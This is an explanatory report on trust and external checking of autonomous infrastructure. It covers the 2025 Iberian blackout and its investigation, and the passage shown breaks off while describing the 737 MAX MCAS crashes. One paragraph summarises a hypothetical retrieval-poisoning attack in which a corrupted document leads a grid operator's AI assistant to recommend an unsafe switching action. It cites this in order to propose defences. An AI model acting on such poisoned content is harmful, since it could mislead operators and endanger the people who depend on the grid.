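# Trust in complex autonomous infrastructure: verification, accountability and the limits of external checks

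## What it means to rely on a system that few people understand

Power grids, hospitals and transport networks increasingly depend on software that acts without waiting for a person. Controllers stabilize a grid faster than an engineer can read a dial, hospital software ranks patients by how likely they are to get worse, and cars in some cities carry passengers without a driver. The people who use, operate or regulate these systems often cannot say what the software will do next. Researchers who study trust in autonomous infrastructure ask what could justify relying on it anyway, who can check it, and who is accountable for the harm when relying on it was a mistake.

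Much infrastructure still runs on conventional automation, for which engineers wrote every rule. In a machine-learning system, a training program instead adjusts a large set of numbers until the system's outputs fit past examples. People can fail to understand either kind of system, though for different reasons.

### The basic terms, applied to a lift

An autonomous system selects and carries out actions in operation without a person approving each one. An ordinary passenger lift qualifies, since nobody signs off each stop. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, sort the supervision of AI in critical infrastructure into four modes, and the definition cuts between two of them. With a human "in the loop", the system cannot proceed until someone approves the action, so it is not autonomous. With a human "on the loop", it proceeds by itself while someone watches and can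 interrupt, so it is. (In their remaining modes, people either take no routine part at all, as in load balancing that happens within milliseconds, or set goals and limits from above.)

Suppose the specification for a lift requires that the car never move with its doors open, and that a brake grip the rails if the car descends too fast. Verification means showing that the lift meets this specification. An engineer holds the doors open and presses a button to check that the car stays still, then runs it above its permitted speed to check that the brake engages. Validation means showing that the specification, and the lift built to it, meet users' needs under real conditions. A hospital lift can pass every verification test and still fail validation because a bed with a drip stand does not fit inside.

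Assurance is the evidence and argument that justify confidence in the lift before and during use. It consists of the test certificates, the rope calculations, the maintenance log, and the reasoning from these to the conclusion that people may ride. In some industries, engineers write that reasoning down as a safety case. An external check is any test, inspection, audit or investigation by a party that neither built nor operates the system, which includes the state inspector's visit but excludes the manufacturer's own testing, however thorough.

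A lift is easy to check because its specification is short, its operating domain (the conditions it is approved for) is a shaft where little changes, and a competent mechanic can understand the whole machine. Large infrastructure usually lacks at least one of these advantages.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Nearly everyone trusts lifts, and nearly all lifts are trustworthy, but either could be true without the other. A system's trustworthiness is how far it will in fact do what people need from it. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as a person's attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. They distinguish this attitude from reliance, which is behaviour. Beliefs about a machine influence how much a person trusts it, and that trust influences whether they intend to use it,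 but the intention leads to reliance only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust the automation completely and still work by hand because there is no time to switch it on.

*Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes the trustworthiness a system has from the trustworthiness people perceive in it. Engineers can work on the first, but people infer the second from whatever cues they have, some of them irrelevant. Studies have found mixed results on whether people trust a system more when it explains itself. Reported trust is also only loosely related to behaviour. Some people say they trust an AI system but do not use it. Newer evidence, including a cross-cultural preprint, shows that the reverse can also happen. The preprint's participants reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, but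 revised their judgements by similar amounts on the advice of either.

Some philosophers would not speak of trusting a machine at all, because they argue that trust requires goodwill or commitment in the trusted party. On their view, people can rely on a machine but can trust only other people. This distinction has practical relevance for infrastructure, because the manufacturer, operator and regulator of a railway signalling system can all make commitments and break them.

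Calibrated trust is reliance that rises and falls with how dependable the system actually is. People have relied on conventional automation both too much and too little. Lee and See's examples of over-reliance include the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not step in after the automated navigation malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for a day or more and ran aground. Under-reliance occurred in paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge mentions a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual.

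Besides trust that is right on average, Lee and See look for resolution, meaning that trust changes noticeably when the machine's capability does, and specificity, meaning that a person trusts particular functions at particular times rather than the whole machine all the time. A driver who considers a lane-keeping system pretty good may be right about its performance over a year but badly wrong about how it will perform on a snowy night.

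People need feedback to learn how far to trust a system. They can see when a weather forecast is wrong, but the operators of a protection device that acts once in ten years get almost no feedback, so they have to base their trust on evidence that somebody else collected.

### Three ways of not understanding

A lift passenger does not need to know how the lift works, because a mechanic knows. The operator of an automated plant, whom Bainbridge discusses, is in a worse position because they must take over when the automation fails.

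Bainbridge criticizes the arrangement in which a machine runs the process and a person stands by for emergencies. Manual skill decays without practice, so the person is rusty when something goes wrong and the job is harder than usual. The person also lacks a current picture of the process. Bainbridge notes that operators in manually run plants might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to build one. Telling the person to keep watching does little to help. Vigilance studies had found that even motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens, and automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. Even an alert person could not check in real time that a computer is following its rules, since the computer handles more variables, faster. The person can only judge whether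 its decisions look acceptable, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". The last irony she describes is that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the most investment in operator training. The same concern now extends to clinicians who work with AI.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) raised an empirical objection in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. They tested a prediction closely related to Bainbridge's argument, that automating more of a task improves performance in routine operation but worsens it when the machine fails. They had expert operators perform realistic control tasks in a full-scope simulator and did not find this trade-off. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the experiment had not properly tested the prediction, which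 came from a meta-analysis of earlier studies. Bainbridge's account seems hard to dispute for operators who only monitor and never practise, but it is less settled how far it holds for an expert crew.

In other systems, such as national grids and airliners, someone understands each part but nobody understands the whole. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow identified two properties of such systems. The first is interactive complexity, which means that parts affect each other in ways no designer planned and no operator can see. The second is tight coupling, which means that each step follows the last so quickly, and with so little slack, that nobody can intervene. Perrow argued that in a system with both properties, small failures will eventually combine into a large accident. He called such accidents "normal" because they come from the system's structure, not because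 they are frequent. Extra safety devices may not prevent them, since each device adds parts that can interact. Sharma and Pursiainen apply the idea to AI in infrastructure, where electricity and communications networks often spread a local failure to other sectors.

Researchers who studied "high-reliability organisations" answered Perrow with counterexamples. Aircraft carriers and air traffic control are complex and tightly coupled, but their crews had run them for years with far fewer disasters than his argument would suggest. Perrow's defenders can rightly reply that an inevitable accident may still be rare, so long periods without one are compatible with his thesis, but this also makes the thesis very hard to refute.

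With many machine-learning systems, nobody can say why a particular input led to a particular output, not even the developers, who can print every number in the model. In 2019 Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, called this "intellectual debt": society uses answers that work and puts off finding out why they work. He thought a little of this debt was often sensible, but that it becomes dangerous as it accumulates, because systems without a theory behind them feed their outputs to one another and nobody can foresee where the combination will fail. The usual objection is that people have long lived comfortably with such debt. Doctors, for example, gave patients aspirin for decades before anyone explained how it worked.

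### Whether anyone needs to understand

In a 2019 article on black-box medicine, the philosopher Alex John London argued that doctors often do not know why a treatment works, and that the history of medicine is full of confident explanations that were false. Someone who insists on an explanation may therefore give up accuracy for a story that is only plausible. London thought patients need careful empirical evidence that the system performs well. He wanted regulators to confine each system to the specific tasks for which someone had shown it to be accurate and reliable.

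His opponents answer that a record covers only the conditions in which it was gathered. Sharma and Pursiainen argue that infrastructure AI trained on historical data can cope with normal variation, but that cascading failures and crises often lie outside that data. A hypothetical controller might err in 1 of every 10,000 ordinary hours and always fail in a rare grid state that occurs in 1 hour out of 100,000. Its overall error rate would be about 1.1 per 10,000 hours. That figure would not reveal that the controller always fails in one condition, and there is about a nine in ten chance that the condition would not occur in a full year of operation.

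The disagreement depends largely on whether the future will resemble the record, and that varies by sector. London's argument is strongest for medicine, where he makes it. A drug usually harms patients one at a time, a trial can recruit the sort of patients who will later take it, and doctors see many of the outcomes. A grid has few of these features. It is a single system, its dangerous states are rare, and a failure can reach everybody at once. A record of ordinary days is therefore poor evidence about how the grid will behave in a dangerous state. Some understanding of the mechanism is worth the effort, because an engineer can use it to work out which untested conditions to worry about. A lift inspector, for example, does not have to wait for a rope to snap to assess the brake, because the brake responds to speed, whatever made the car fall. The engineer's understanding may be wrong, as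 London would point out, but tests can expose that too.

### Does trust run ahead of understanding?

Uptime Institute (2024), which studies and advises the data-centre industry, asked operators in three successive years whether they would trust AI to make operational decisions in a data centre, assuming adequate training on historic data. The share answering no rose from 24% in 2022 to 37% in 2023 and 42% in 2024. Uptime Institute interpreted the rise to mean that operators trust AI less the more they learn about it. These results give little support to the common complaint that people come to trust automation faster than they come to understand it.

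That reading goes beyond the data. The question did not measure what anyone understood, and Uptime Institute attributed part of the decline to publicity about failures of generative AI, which is different from the simple, well-proven models it credits with good results in industrial settings. Over the same period, the number of operators with AI in production grew rapidly, so use rose along with stated distrust, much as Everett and colleagues' work would suggest. Trust as an attitude did not get ahead of anything here, though trust in the sense of reliance may have.

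The series also stops in 2024. The *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2025* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025) replaced the yes-or-no question with a list of uses, and the 2026 edition (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) repeated the list.

| Operators who would let AI make decisions on | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of sensor data and alarms | 73% | 71% |
| Predictive maintenance | 70% | 65% |
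| Drafting of operating procedures | 55% | 55% |
| Equipment settings, such as cooling set points | 35% | 31% |
| Staffing and shifts | 21% | 24% |
| Configuration changes to equipment | 14% | 16% |
| None of these | 6% | 9% |

With a little over 600 answers a year, a change of two points could easily be chance, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large for that. Most operators would let AI read the sensors, but very few would let it reconfigure the electrical and mechanical plant. This looks like what Lee and See mean by specificity, although the question did not specify the type of AI, so operators may have had different software in mind. Data-centre operators are also specialists who can refuse a product, whereas patients and train passengers seldom have the knowledge or the choice. These figures therefore can't be used to infer how well calibrated the trust of patients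 or passengers is.

### What an outside checker needs

Users of a system that rarely fails cannot judge for themselves how much to trust it, and operators cannot follow the computer in real time. Outside checkers therefore have to supply the evidence, and to do that well they need access, expertise, independence and the power to stop the system.

A lift inspector has access to the machine room. Someone who examines software from outside may get only a black-box test, which shows inputs and outputs but not the code, the model or the development records. Such a test would find the always-failing grid state described above only if the tester tried it. Outside examiners also need operating logs and incident reports, which operators have reasons to withhold. Donnellan and colleagues wrote in 2025 that data-centre outages often go unreported or are reported with few details. In the 2026 survey,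 they wrote that the few organisations with experience of specialised data-centre AI are in no rush to share their results because they fear losing a competitive advantage.

Access to a system helps a checker little if the checker cannot interpret what it finds. One trained inspector can assess a lift, but when knowledge of a system is spread across many specialists, checking it takes a team that understands both their fields and how those fields interact. When nobody can explain a learned model, expertise is mostly knowing how to design tests for it. The people who know most about a new system tend to be the ones who built it, which makes it hard to find checkers who are both expert and independent. A checker is independent to the extent that its income and its staff's careers do not depend on its findings, and its information does not depend on the organisation it is checking. Dependence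 for information is the easiest to overlook. A regulator with its own budget and no ties to industry still depends on the manufacturer if it sees only the manufacturer's test report.

An external checker also needs the power to stop the system, or it can only publish its findings and hope that someone acts on them. The EU's AI Act, as Sharma and Pursiainen describe it, requires that people with the necessary competence, training and authority be able to oversee high-risk AI in critical infrastructure. Those people generally work for the operator, though, so the requirement does not by itself let an outsider stop the system. Stopping it can also be dangerous. Bainbridge distinguished processes that an operator can shut down simply and cheaply from those that someone has to stabilise instead, such as an aircraft in flight. People can take the stairs when an inspector seals a lift, but a regulator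 who orders a grid operator to turn off its control software needs something to put in its place. Fewer people can do the work by hand the longer the automation has run.

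## The Iberian blackout of April 2025 and the automation of power grids

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the power grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. More than 50 million people lost electricity, in parts of Spain for as long as 16 hours. The outage disrupted trains, traffic signals and telecommunications. ENTSO-E, the association of the companies that run Europe's high-voltage grids, set up a panel of 49 experts under EU law to find out why the grids collapsed. The panel published its 472-page final report in March 2026, and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* describes the report in detail.

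The automation involved was conventional, and machine learning plays no part in the panel's account of the collapse. The grid went down partly because many of the relays and controllers operated as their owners had configured them.

### Voltage, reactive power and protection settings

Voltage is the electrical pressure that drives current through a wire. Most of Europe keeps its 400-kilovolt (kV) transmission lines between 380 and 420 kV, because equipment works badly when voltage is too low and its insulation can fail when voltage is too high. Frequency is practically the same throughout a connected grid, but voltage can be dangerously high in one province and normal in the next.

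In an alternating-current grid, part of the power does work in motors and lamps. This is called active power and is measured in megawatts (MW). Another part, reactive power, moves back and forth as electric and magnetic fields build up and die away in lines and machines. It does no work, but it affects voltage. A surplus of reactive power in an area raises the voltage there, and a shortage lowers it. Long lines absorb reactive power when they carry a lot of current but produce it when they carry little, and something else then has to absorb the surplus.

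Spain relied on several kinds of equipment to regulate voltage. Shunt reactors are large coils that absorb reactive power whenever they are in service, and Spanish operators switched them by hand. Synchronous generators, the big spinning machines in gas, hydroelectric and nuclear plants, can absorb more or less reactive power as voltage changes. Solar farms connect through inverters, which turn the direct current from the panels into alternating current for the grid. Inverters can regulate voltage too, but under the Spanish rules of the time, renewable plants ran at a fixed power factor, so their reactive power stayed in constant proportion to their active power. A solar farm that absorbed 20 units of reactive power while producing 100 MW would absorb only 10 units when its output fell to 50 MW, even if voltage was rising.

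A power plant's protection settings determine how high the voltage can rise, and for how long, before a relay disconnects the plant to prevent equipment damage. The relay acts without human approval, so it is a small autonomous system. Losing many plants at once endangers a grid, so grid rules require plants to stay connected up to a set voltage. Spain left little room between that voltage and the highest it permitted on the grid. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), the panel's briefing for journalists, gives an upper limit of 420 kV for Portugal and 435 kV for Spain, where voltage could reach that level on occasion. According to Power Magazine, Spanish generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they entered service. The highest permitted voltage was therefore at most 5 kV below the level above which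 plants could disconnect.

### From two oscillations to a collapse

Voltage had been growing more variable since about nine that morning, though most readings stayed within limits. The grid then went through two oscillations, in which power surges back and forth between regions. The first lasted from 12:03 to 12:08 and swung about every 1.6 seconds. The panel traced it to unstable power electronics in one area of southern Spain. The second lasted from 12:19 to 12:22 and swung every five seconds, in a well-known pattern where large areas of the continental grid move against each other.

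Operators in Spain and France followed a shared protocol to damp both oscillations. They cut Spain's exports and reconnected internal lines, so less power flowed over more lines. The lightly loaded lines produced more reactive power, and voltage rose. Voltage had also dipped during the oscillations, and operators had disconnected some shunt reactors to support it, so fewer reactors were absorbing reactive power afterwards.

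ENTSO-E counts the damping of the oscillations as a success. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) is more critical. The review, by an American electricity research institute, notes that oscillations kept returning that morning and concludes that the operators damped them without removing the cause. Two generating companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for the review, and both stand to gain if the operator's conduct looks poor. Still, the two assessments are compatible, since a measure can stop one oscillation without preventing the next.

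By 12:32 the oscillations had subsided and voltage was below 420 kV. The rest took less than 90 seconds.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Voltage rises at many points; large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, and with it 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Two substations near Badajoz lose 727 MW of solar generation |
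| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | A further 928 MW of wind and solar generation disconnects in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe; automatic load shedding starts |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France, the last connection, disconnects |

The three groups of disconnections add up to about 2.0 GW. The total usually given, more than 2.5 GW in about 78 seconds, evidently also includes output that plants had reduced without disconnecting. That earlier reduction raised the voltage before any large plant had tripped, because the plants ran at a fixed power factor and so absorbed less reactive power as they produced less.

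From then on the process fed itself:

1. Voltage at a plant or its transformer passes the protection threshold, and a relay disconnects the plant.
2. The plant stops delivering active power. It also stops absorbing reactive power, which remains on the grid as a surplus.
3. The surplus raises voltage at neighbouring plants. Lines that carried the lost plant's output now carry less, so they produce more reactive power themselves.
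4. High voltage trips rooftop solar inverters as well. Homes and businesses then draw more from the main grid, and the changed flows leave some transmission lines even more lightly loaded.
5. Voltage reaches the threshold of the next plant, and its relay disconnects it.

Each relay protected its own plant but made conditions worse for the rest. This is close to a textbook case of what Perrow called interactive complexity and tight coupling. The Badajoz disconnection came 19 seconds after the one in Granada, and the next group followed about one second later.

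The panel found that many protection settings diverged from the applicable requirements or did not fit the needs of the grid. Some plants had thresholds below the legal limits. Enlit's coverage of the findings mentions thresholds applied to voltage measured away from the plant's connection point, and relays that tripped at once instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass. Correct settings might have stopped the cascade early or, because the margin was so small, delayed it by only a few seconds.

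Spain and Portugal had automatic defences, and the panel confirmed that they worked as required. They were designed mainly for a shortage of generation, which makes the grid's frequency fall, and they respond by disconnecting customers until demand matches supply. Disconnecting customers does not absorb surplus reactive power, and EPRI noted that it can make overvoltage worse. In the terms used for the lift, the defences passed verification but failed validation, because the specification did not anticipate a collapse that began with high voltage.

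Operators manually controlled the shunt reactors that could have helped. At 12:32 about 58% of the country's shunt reactor capacity was in service, and operators had no time to connect the rest. EPRI counted more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning that affected voltage control, and warned that so many can make it harder for operators to understand the state of the grid. The Spanish operators were busy, unlike the standby operators Bainbridge worried about, but they were doing by hand a job that had to be done as fast as relays act.

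Euronews (2026) reported that the outage had raised doubts about Spain's dependence on renewable energy and its planned exit from nuclear power, though the government and some experts rejected the link. The panel's simulations provide some evidence on this question. In them, more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade, but more inertia, the resistance of heavy spinning machines to changes of speed, would not have kept Iberia synchronised with the rest of Europe. Renewable plants clearly contributed, but largely because of how the rules required them to run, and the panel considered the remedies already technically feasible.

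### What the panel could not establish

The panel had the expertise it needed, but it was only partly an external check. Its members came from grid operators, regional coordination centres and energy regulators. Two experts from unaffected operators, in Austria and Hungary, led it, but ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) also lists a member from Red Eléctrica, which runs the Spanish grid, and three from the CNMC, Spain's markets and competition regulator.

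The larger difficulty was access to data. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) reproduces the panel's explanation that it could not identify why some generating units tripped before the blackout, because fault records were missing. The owners all said they had none. This may well be true, but an outsider cannot easily tell whether a record never existed or its owner chose not to hand it over. The panel was also unsure of the exact order of events, because clocks on different equipment did not agree closely enough, and it warned that its list of disconnections might be incomplete.

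The behaviour of rooftop solar was even harder to reconstruct. Distribution companies, which run the local networks, had no actual production data for units below 1 MW, pv magazine reported. Two inverter manufacturers volunteered aggregate data, in which tripping clearly increased with transmission voltage. These figures are the main evidence for a part of the failure that nobody was monitoring, but they don't cover other manufacturers' inverters. Another 208 MW of small wind and solar units quickly reduced output or disconnected for reasons that remain unknown.

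Grid operators in Portugal and France gave the panel their data on time, but collecting information from third parties in Spain "proved more challenging", according to the panel, as quoted in ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring*. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* describes earlier difficulty getting data from several Spanish distribution and generating companies. The panel had a legal mandate to investigate, but it depended for much of its evidence on companies that might later face sanctions because of that evidence.

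EPRI also noted that published reports do not document which software tools Red Eléctrica's operators had to judge the state of the grid, or how well those tools worked. EPRI wrote that such tools typically refresh every five or ten minutes, so operators who switch equipment quickly can make another change before the tools show the effects of the last one. It is therefore unclear how much the Spanish operators could see of the effects of their own actions.

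A WattClarity writer wondered how complete the panel's list of causes could be, given these gaps. Álvaro de la Puente, an electrical engineer at the University of León, told Science Media Centre Spain that the report's data and methods were generally sound. Both views are reasonable. Voltage measurements and simulations support the broad mechanism, and a few missing fault records are unlikely to overturn it. The missing records matter more for deciding which plants disconnected too early, and therefore who broke the rules.

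One weakness of the official scale for grading grid incidents is that it counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds. *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (gruizlegal, 2026) reproduces a section of the report in which the panel explains that voltage in Spain was more than 10% above its reference value for 16 seconds. The event qualified for the top grade because it was a blackout, but an auditor who looked only for voltage violations by that standard would have found none in Spain. The oscillations did not violate any of the scale's criteria either.

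### What the panel recommended

The panel made 22 recommendations. On voltage, it recommended that generators adjust to voltage wherever possible instead of running at a fixed power factor, and that grid operators automate their shunt reactors and monitor in real time how much more reactive power they can absorb. It also said Spain should keep voltage between 380 and 420 kV to restore a margin below the disconnection limits. Operators should check plants' protection settings, and small solar units should be able to stay connected during short periods of high voltage.

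The panel asked for a permanent framework under which grid operators, distributors and generators share records in a standard form, so that investigators need not negotiate legal terms after each incident. It wanted these companies to practise until they can deliver the records within 24 hours of a major event. It also recommended investigating every unexpected disconnection in normal operation. This may be the most useful of its recommendations, because EPRI found that overvoltage had frequently disconnected generators and customers in Spain before April 2025. Protection devices seldom provide feedback on their settings, and each of those small events was a chance to find a wrong one.

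The panel called its recommendations voluntary, and checking whether companies adopt them lies outside its mandate. Advice alone may not be enough. ENTSO-E describes the blackout as the first of its kind, but according to Power Magazine, the panel found its root causes remarkably similar to those of a 2024 incident in southeast Europe, and two of the panel's recommendations amend ones made after that incident.

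### Who was responsible?

The panel left it to national authorities to assign blame. According to the record of the Congreso de los Diputados, the CNMC repeated this point there and described the report as purely technical. Meanwhile, the companies had been blaming each other.

In an April 2026 press release, Red Eléctrica (2026) said that it "did not fail". It pointed to one plant that, by its account, people in the sector were discussing as the blackout's origin within hours, and it acknowledged that others deny this. According to Nació Digital's *La CNMC obre 20 expedients sancionadors a diverses empreses*, Red Eléctrica more generally blames power stations for absorbing less reactive power than they should have.

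The power companies answer that Red Eléctrica scheduled too few plants able to control voltage. Marina Serrano, the president of their association Aelec, said in June 2026 that the operator had run the grid on the day of the blackout with the year's lowest level of synchronous generation. She also said it had failed to correct a weakness that had already produced several alerts (Bolsamania, *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón*, 2026). EPRI's review supports part of this. The number of voltage-controlling units scheduled was the lowest recorded in 2025, and nobody had replaced a generator that became unavailable the night before. A speaker at an inquiry of the Congreso de los Diputados said that Iberdrola and other companies had warned the operator about oscillations and abnormal voltages on the morning of the blackout and in the days before it.

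The panel found shortcomings at both the grid operator and the power stations. Red Eléctrica switched its reactors by hand and did not monitor in real time the gap between the reactive power it expected from power stations and what they delivered. Several conventional generators broke a rule requiring their reactive power to match a reference value at least 75% of the time. (Some press reports wrongly said the plants had delivered less than 75% of the required amount.) A plant could meet this rule and still miss its reference value at a critical moment. The rule also did not specify how fast a plant must respond, and there was no penalty for breaking it.

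If the panel is right that no factor alone would have caused the collapse, each company can truthfully say that the grid might have survived if another company had behaved differently. This is a poor defence because it excuses every company equally, but it explains why the CNMC has pursued breaches of particular rules and avoided the question of who caused the blackout.

The CNMC's first report on the blackout, in March 2026, was consultative, as the CNMC (2026) stressed, and named no culprits. But it found that existing rules and tools would have allowed the system to avoid the failure. On 17 April the regulator opened a case against Red Eléctrica for a "very serious" infringement, connected with how the company had scheduled the mix of power stations for the day of the blackout, and 19 cases against generators for "serious" infringements. Libertad Digital's *La CNMC abre expediente a Red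 Electrica por infracción "muy grave"* (2026) reported that the proceedings could last nine to eighteen months and that, in the CNMC's words, they did not in themselves attribute the cause to anyone. The regulator had found signs of non-compliance, some of it over long periods.

A week later the CNMC opened 35 more cases, according to Diari Catalunya's *CNMC expands investigations into 2025 blackout with 35 new sanctions*. Nineteen were against Iberdrola and none against Red Eléctrica. Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026) reported that in October the CNMC expected to close about fifty cases in March 2027 and to leave Red Eléctrica's until last.

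By early December 2026 the CNMC had calculated its first proposed fines. They are for minor infringements, which carry a maximum fine of 600,000 euros, according to Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026). El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) reported that the regulator might downgrade some cases from serious to minor, and that only three were very serious, including the one against Red Eléctrica's parent company, Redeia. One maximum fine for a minor infringement would equal about one euro cent for each person who lost power. The fines punish breaches of rules, and compensation for customers' losses is a separate legal question.

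The CNMC is not a wholly detached judge either. Its staff sat on the panel, which criticized the regulatory framework as well. The panel told regulators to monitor whether their rules work and to back them with incentives and penalties. A regulator that fines companies for long-standing breaches has to explain why it did not act sooner.

In October 2026 the CNMC criticised Red Eléctrica again, this time over the restoration of power. González (2026), in *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*, described a report of 30 September based on inspections of nine hydroelectric stations and one distribution company. After a total blackout, a grid has to restart from a few stations that can start without outside power. The CNMC called the recovery "swift and effective", but found that nobody had tested the whole process beforehand and that some stations in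 the emergency plans were unavailable on the day. It asked Red Eléctrica to monitor these stations more closely and to prevent their planned outages from coinciding. The expert panel had reported that several regional restarts failed and that neighbouring areas had to supply the power instead, and it recommended realistic tests every three years. The recovery in April 2025 is some evidence that the plan works, but it is only one case, and operators had to improvise around the missing stations.

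### What learned controllers would change

Some grid operators in the United States and elsewhere already use AI to monitor transmission lines, isolate faults and predict supply and demand, according to RAND, an American research organisation. Much of this software informs people or handles narrow tasks, and it is unclear how often it acts by itself. RAND recommends that regulators require power companies to report any use of AI in the electricity system, which suggests that no full list exists.

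RAND's researchers modelled how such systems might affect Europe during one very cold week. Software that adjusts heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by around 10%. Software that moves demand to cheaper hours improved reserves but barely changed prices, and automatic control of wind turbines saved almost nothing.

A separate RAND working paper used thousands of simulations to examine what happens as AI spreads among the companies that operate a grid. Overall performance held up at first but began to decline after what the paper called "a critical mass" of operators had AI. These operators chose from a much wider range of actions. Operators without AI could not understand those actions and struggled to respond as grid performance began to fluctuate.

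These simulations show one way a grid could get worse, but not how likely that is on a real grid. The decline also occurred with a mixture of operators with and without AI, so the result may not apply to a grid where every operator has it. Even so, the mechanism resembles the Iberian one. In both cases, actions that make sense for one participant cause trouble for others, and testing each controller separately would miss the problem. If many buildings ran similar software and responded to the same price at the same moment, they could plausibly cause the kind of sudden change in power flow that helped raise Spanish voltages, without any relay or learned controller malfunctioning.

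Investigators would probably find a blackout harder to explain if a learned controller had been involved. A relay's setting is a voltage and a delay, which an engineer can read and compare with the rule. The Iberian panel struggled to obtain even such records. To reconstruct what a learned controller did, it would have needed the version of the model in use at that second, all the inputs the model received, and a way to run it again. Even with these, investigators might not be able to explain why the controller acted as it did. RAND's researchers raise this possibility, and also say that a controller might make erratic decisions in emergencies that are poorly represented in its training data. The April blackout was the first in Europe to develop from cascading overvoltage, so a controller trained on earlier European records would have had no example of such a blackout.

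Speed is the best argument for more automation after April 2025, but it does not settle whether that automation should use machine learning. An automatic shunt reactor can connect when voltage passes a fixed threshold, and the panel's recommendation to control these devices automatically does not require machine learning. A learned controller might do better where many devices have to act together. To justify using one, an operator would have to show that it improves on the fixed threshold by enough to outweigh the loss of a setting outsiders can read.

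AI that only gives advice can also affect the grid. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical assistant that helps a transmission operator diagnose faults. An attacker corrupts one of the documents it draws on, and it recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action. A hurried operator accepts the advice because it looks like normal procedure, and other tools may then reuse the same wrong information. The assistant is not autonomous, since a person approved the action, but that approval adds little protection. Thapa and colleagues propose "bounded deployment", which limits an AI system's permissions and connections, provides a way to undo its actions, and requires a person's approval at certain points.

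Official guidance takes a similar position. In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), its Australian counterpart and agencies from several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the hardware and software that control physical processes, such as those in a substation or a water plant. The agencies ask operators to understand the particular risks of AI, establish that each use is worthwhile, govern and test the models continuously, maintain human oversight, and plan for AI failures. The guidance is not binding and does not require operators to show outsiders the results.

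People can realistically oversee decisions that take minutes, such as which power stations to schedule for the next day. Human oversight would not have helped between the disconnection in Badajoz and those that followed about a second later. A controller that acts that fast needs a fixed range of permitted actions and a simple fallback rule, both set in advance, and, where feasible, a mathematical proof that it stays within that range.

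## A regulator that depends on its contractors: the 737 MAX and the US ground stop of 2026

The Iberian investigators lacked fault records that only the power companies could have supplied. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) routinely depends on companies in a similar way. It authorises Boeing's own employees to check much of Boeing's design work, and a contractor, L3Harris, owns the network that carries radar and radio signals to its air traffic controllers. The Boeing arrangement came under scrutiny after two 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, and the L3Harris arrangement after a network failure on 13 November 2026 stopped departures across the United States for more than four hours. The crashes and the network failure involved conventional automation, not machine learning.

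### How one sensor could bring down an airliner

On 29 October 2018 a 737 MAX of the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. In both aircraft a flight-control function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor gave false readings.

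Boeing added MCAS because the MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and further forward. At a high angle of attack, when the wing meets the air steeply, the engine housings produce lift and tend to raise the nose. A pilot pulling back on the controls would then feel them grow lighter as the aircraft neared a stall, which US rules don't allow. MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted, and it acted without the pilot's approval.

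MCAS took the angle from a vane on the side of the nose. The MAX has two such vanes and two flight-control computers, but only one computer ran MCAS on any given flight, and it read only the vane on its own side. If that vane gave a false high reading, MCAS tilted the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees in roughly ten seconds, without checking the other vane. The pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading was still high five seconds after they let go, MCAS started again, however often it had already acted. The stabiliser could tilt a little under five degrees in that direction, so two full, uncorrected activations would take it practically to its limit.

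On the Lion Air flight, the vane read about 21 degrees too high. The captain countered MCAS more than twenty times before he handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too short, and the aircraft dived. Another crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft the evening before. With a third pilot in the cockpit to help, they switched off power to the stabiliser motor and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew, who flew after Boeing and the FAA had reminded pilots of that procedure, also switched off the power, but the aircraft was by then going too fast for them to turn the hand wheel that moves the stabiliser without the motor. They switched the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

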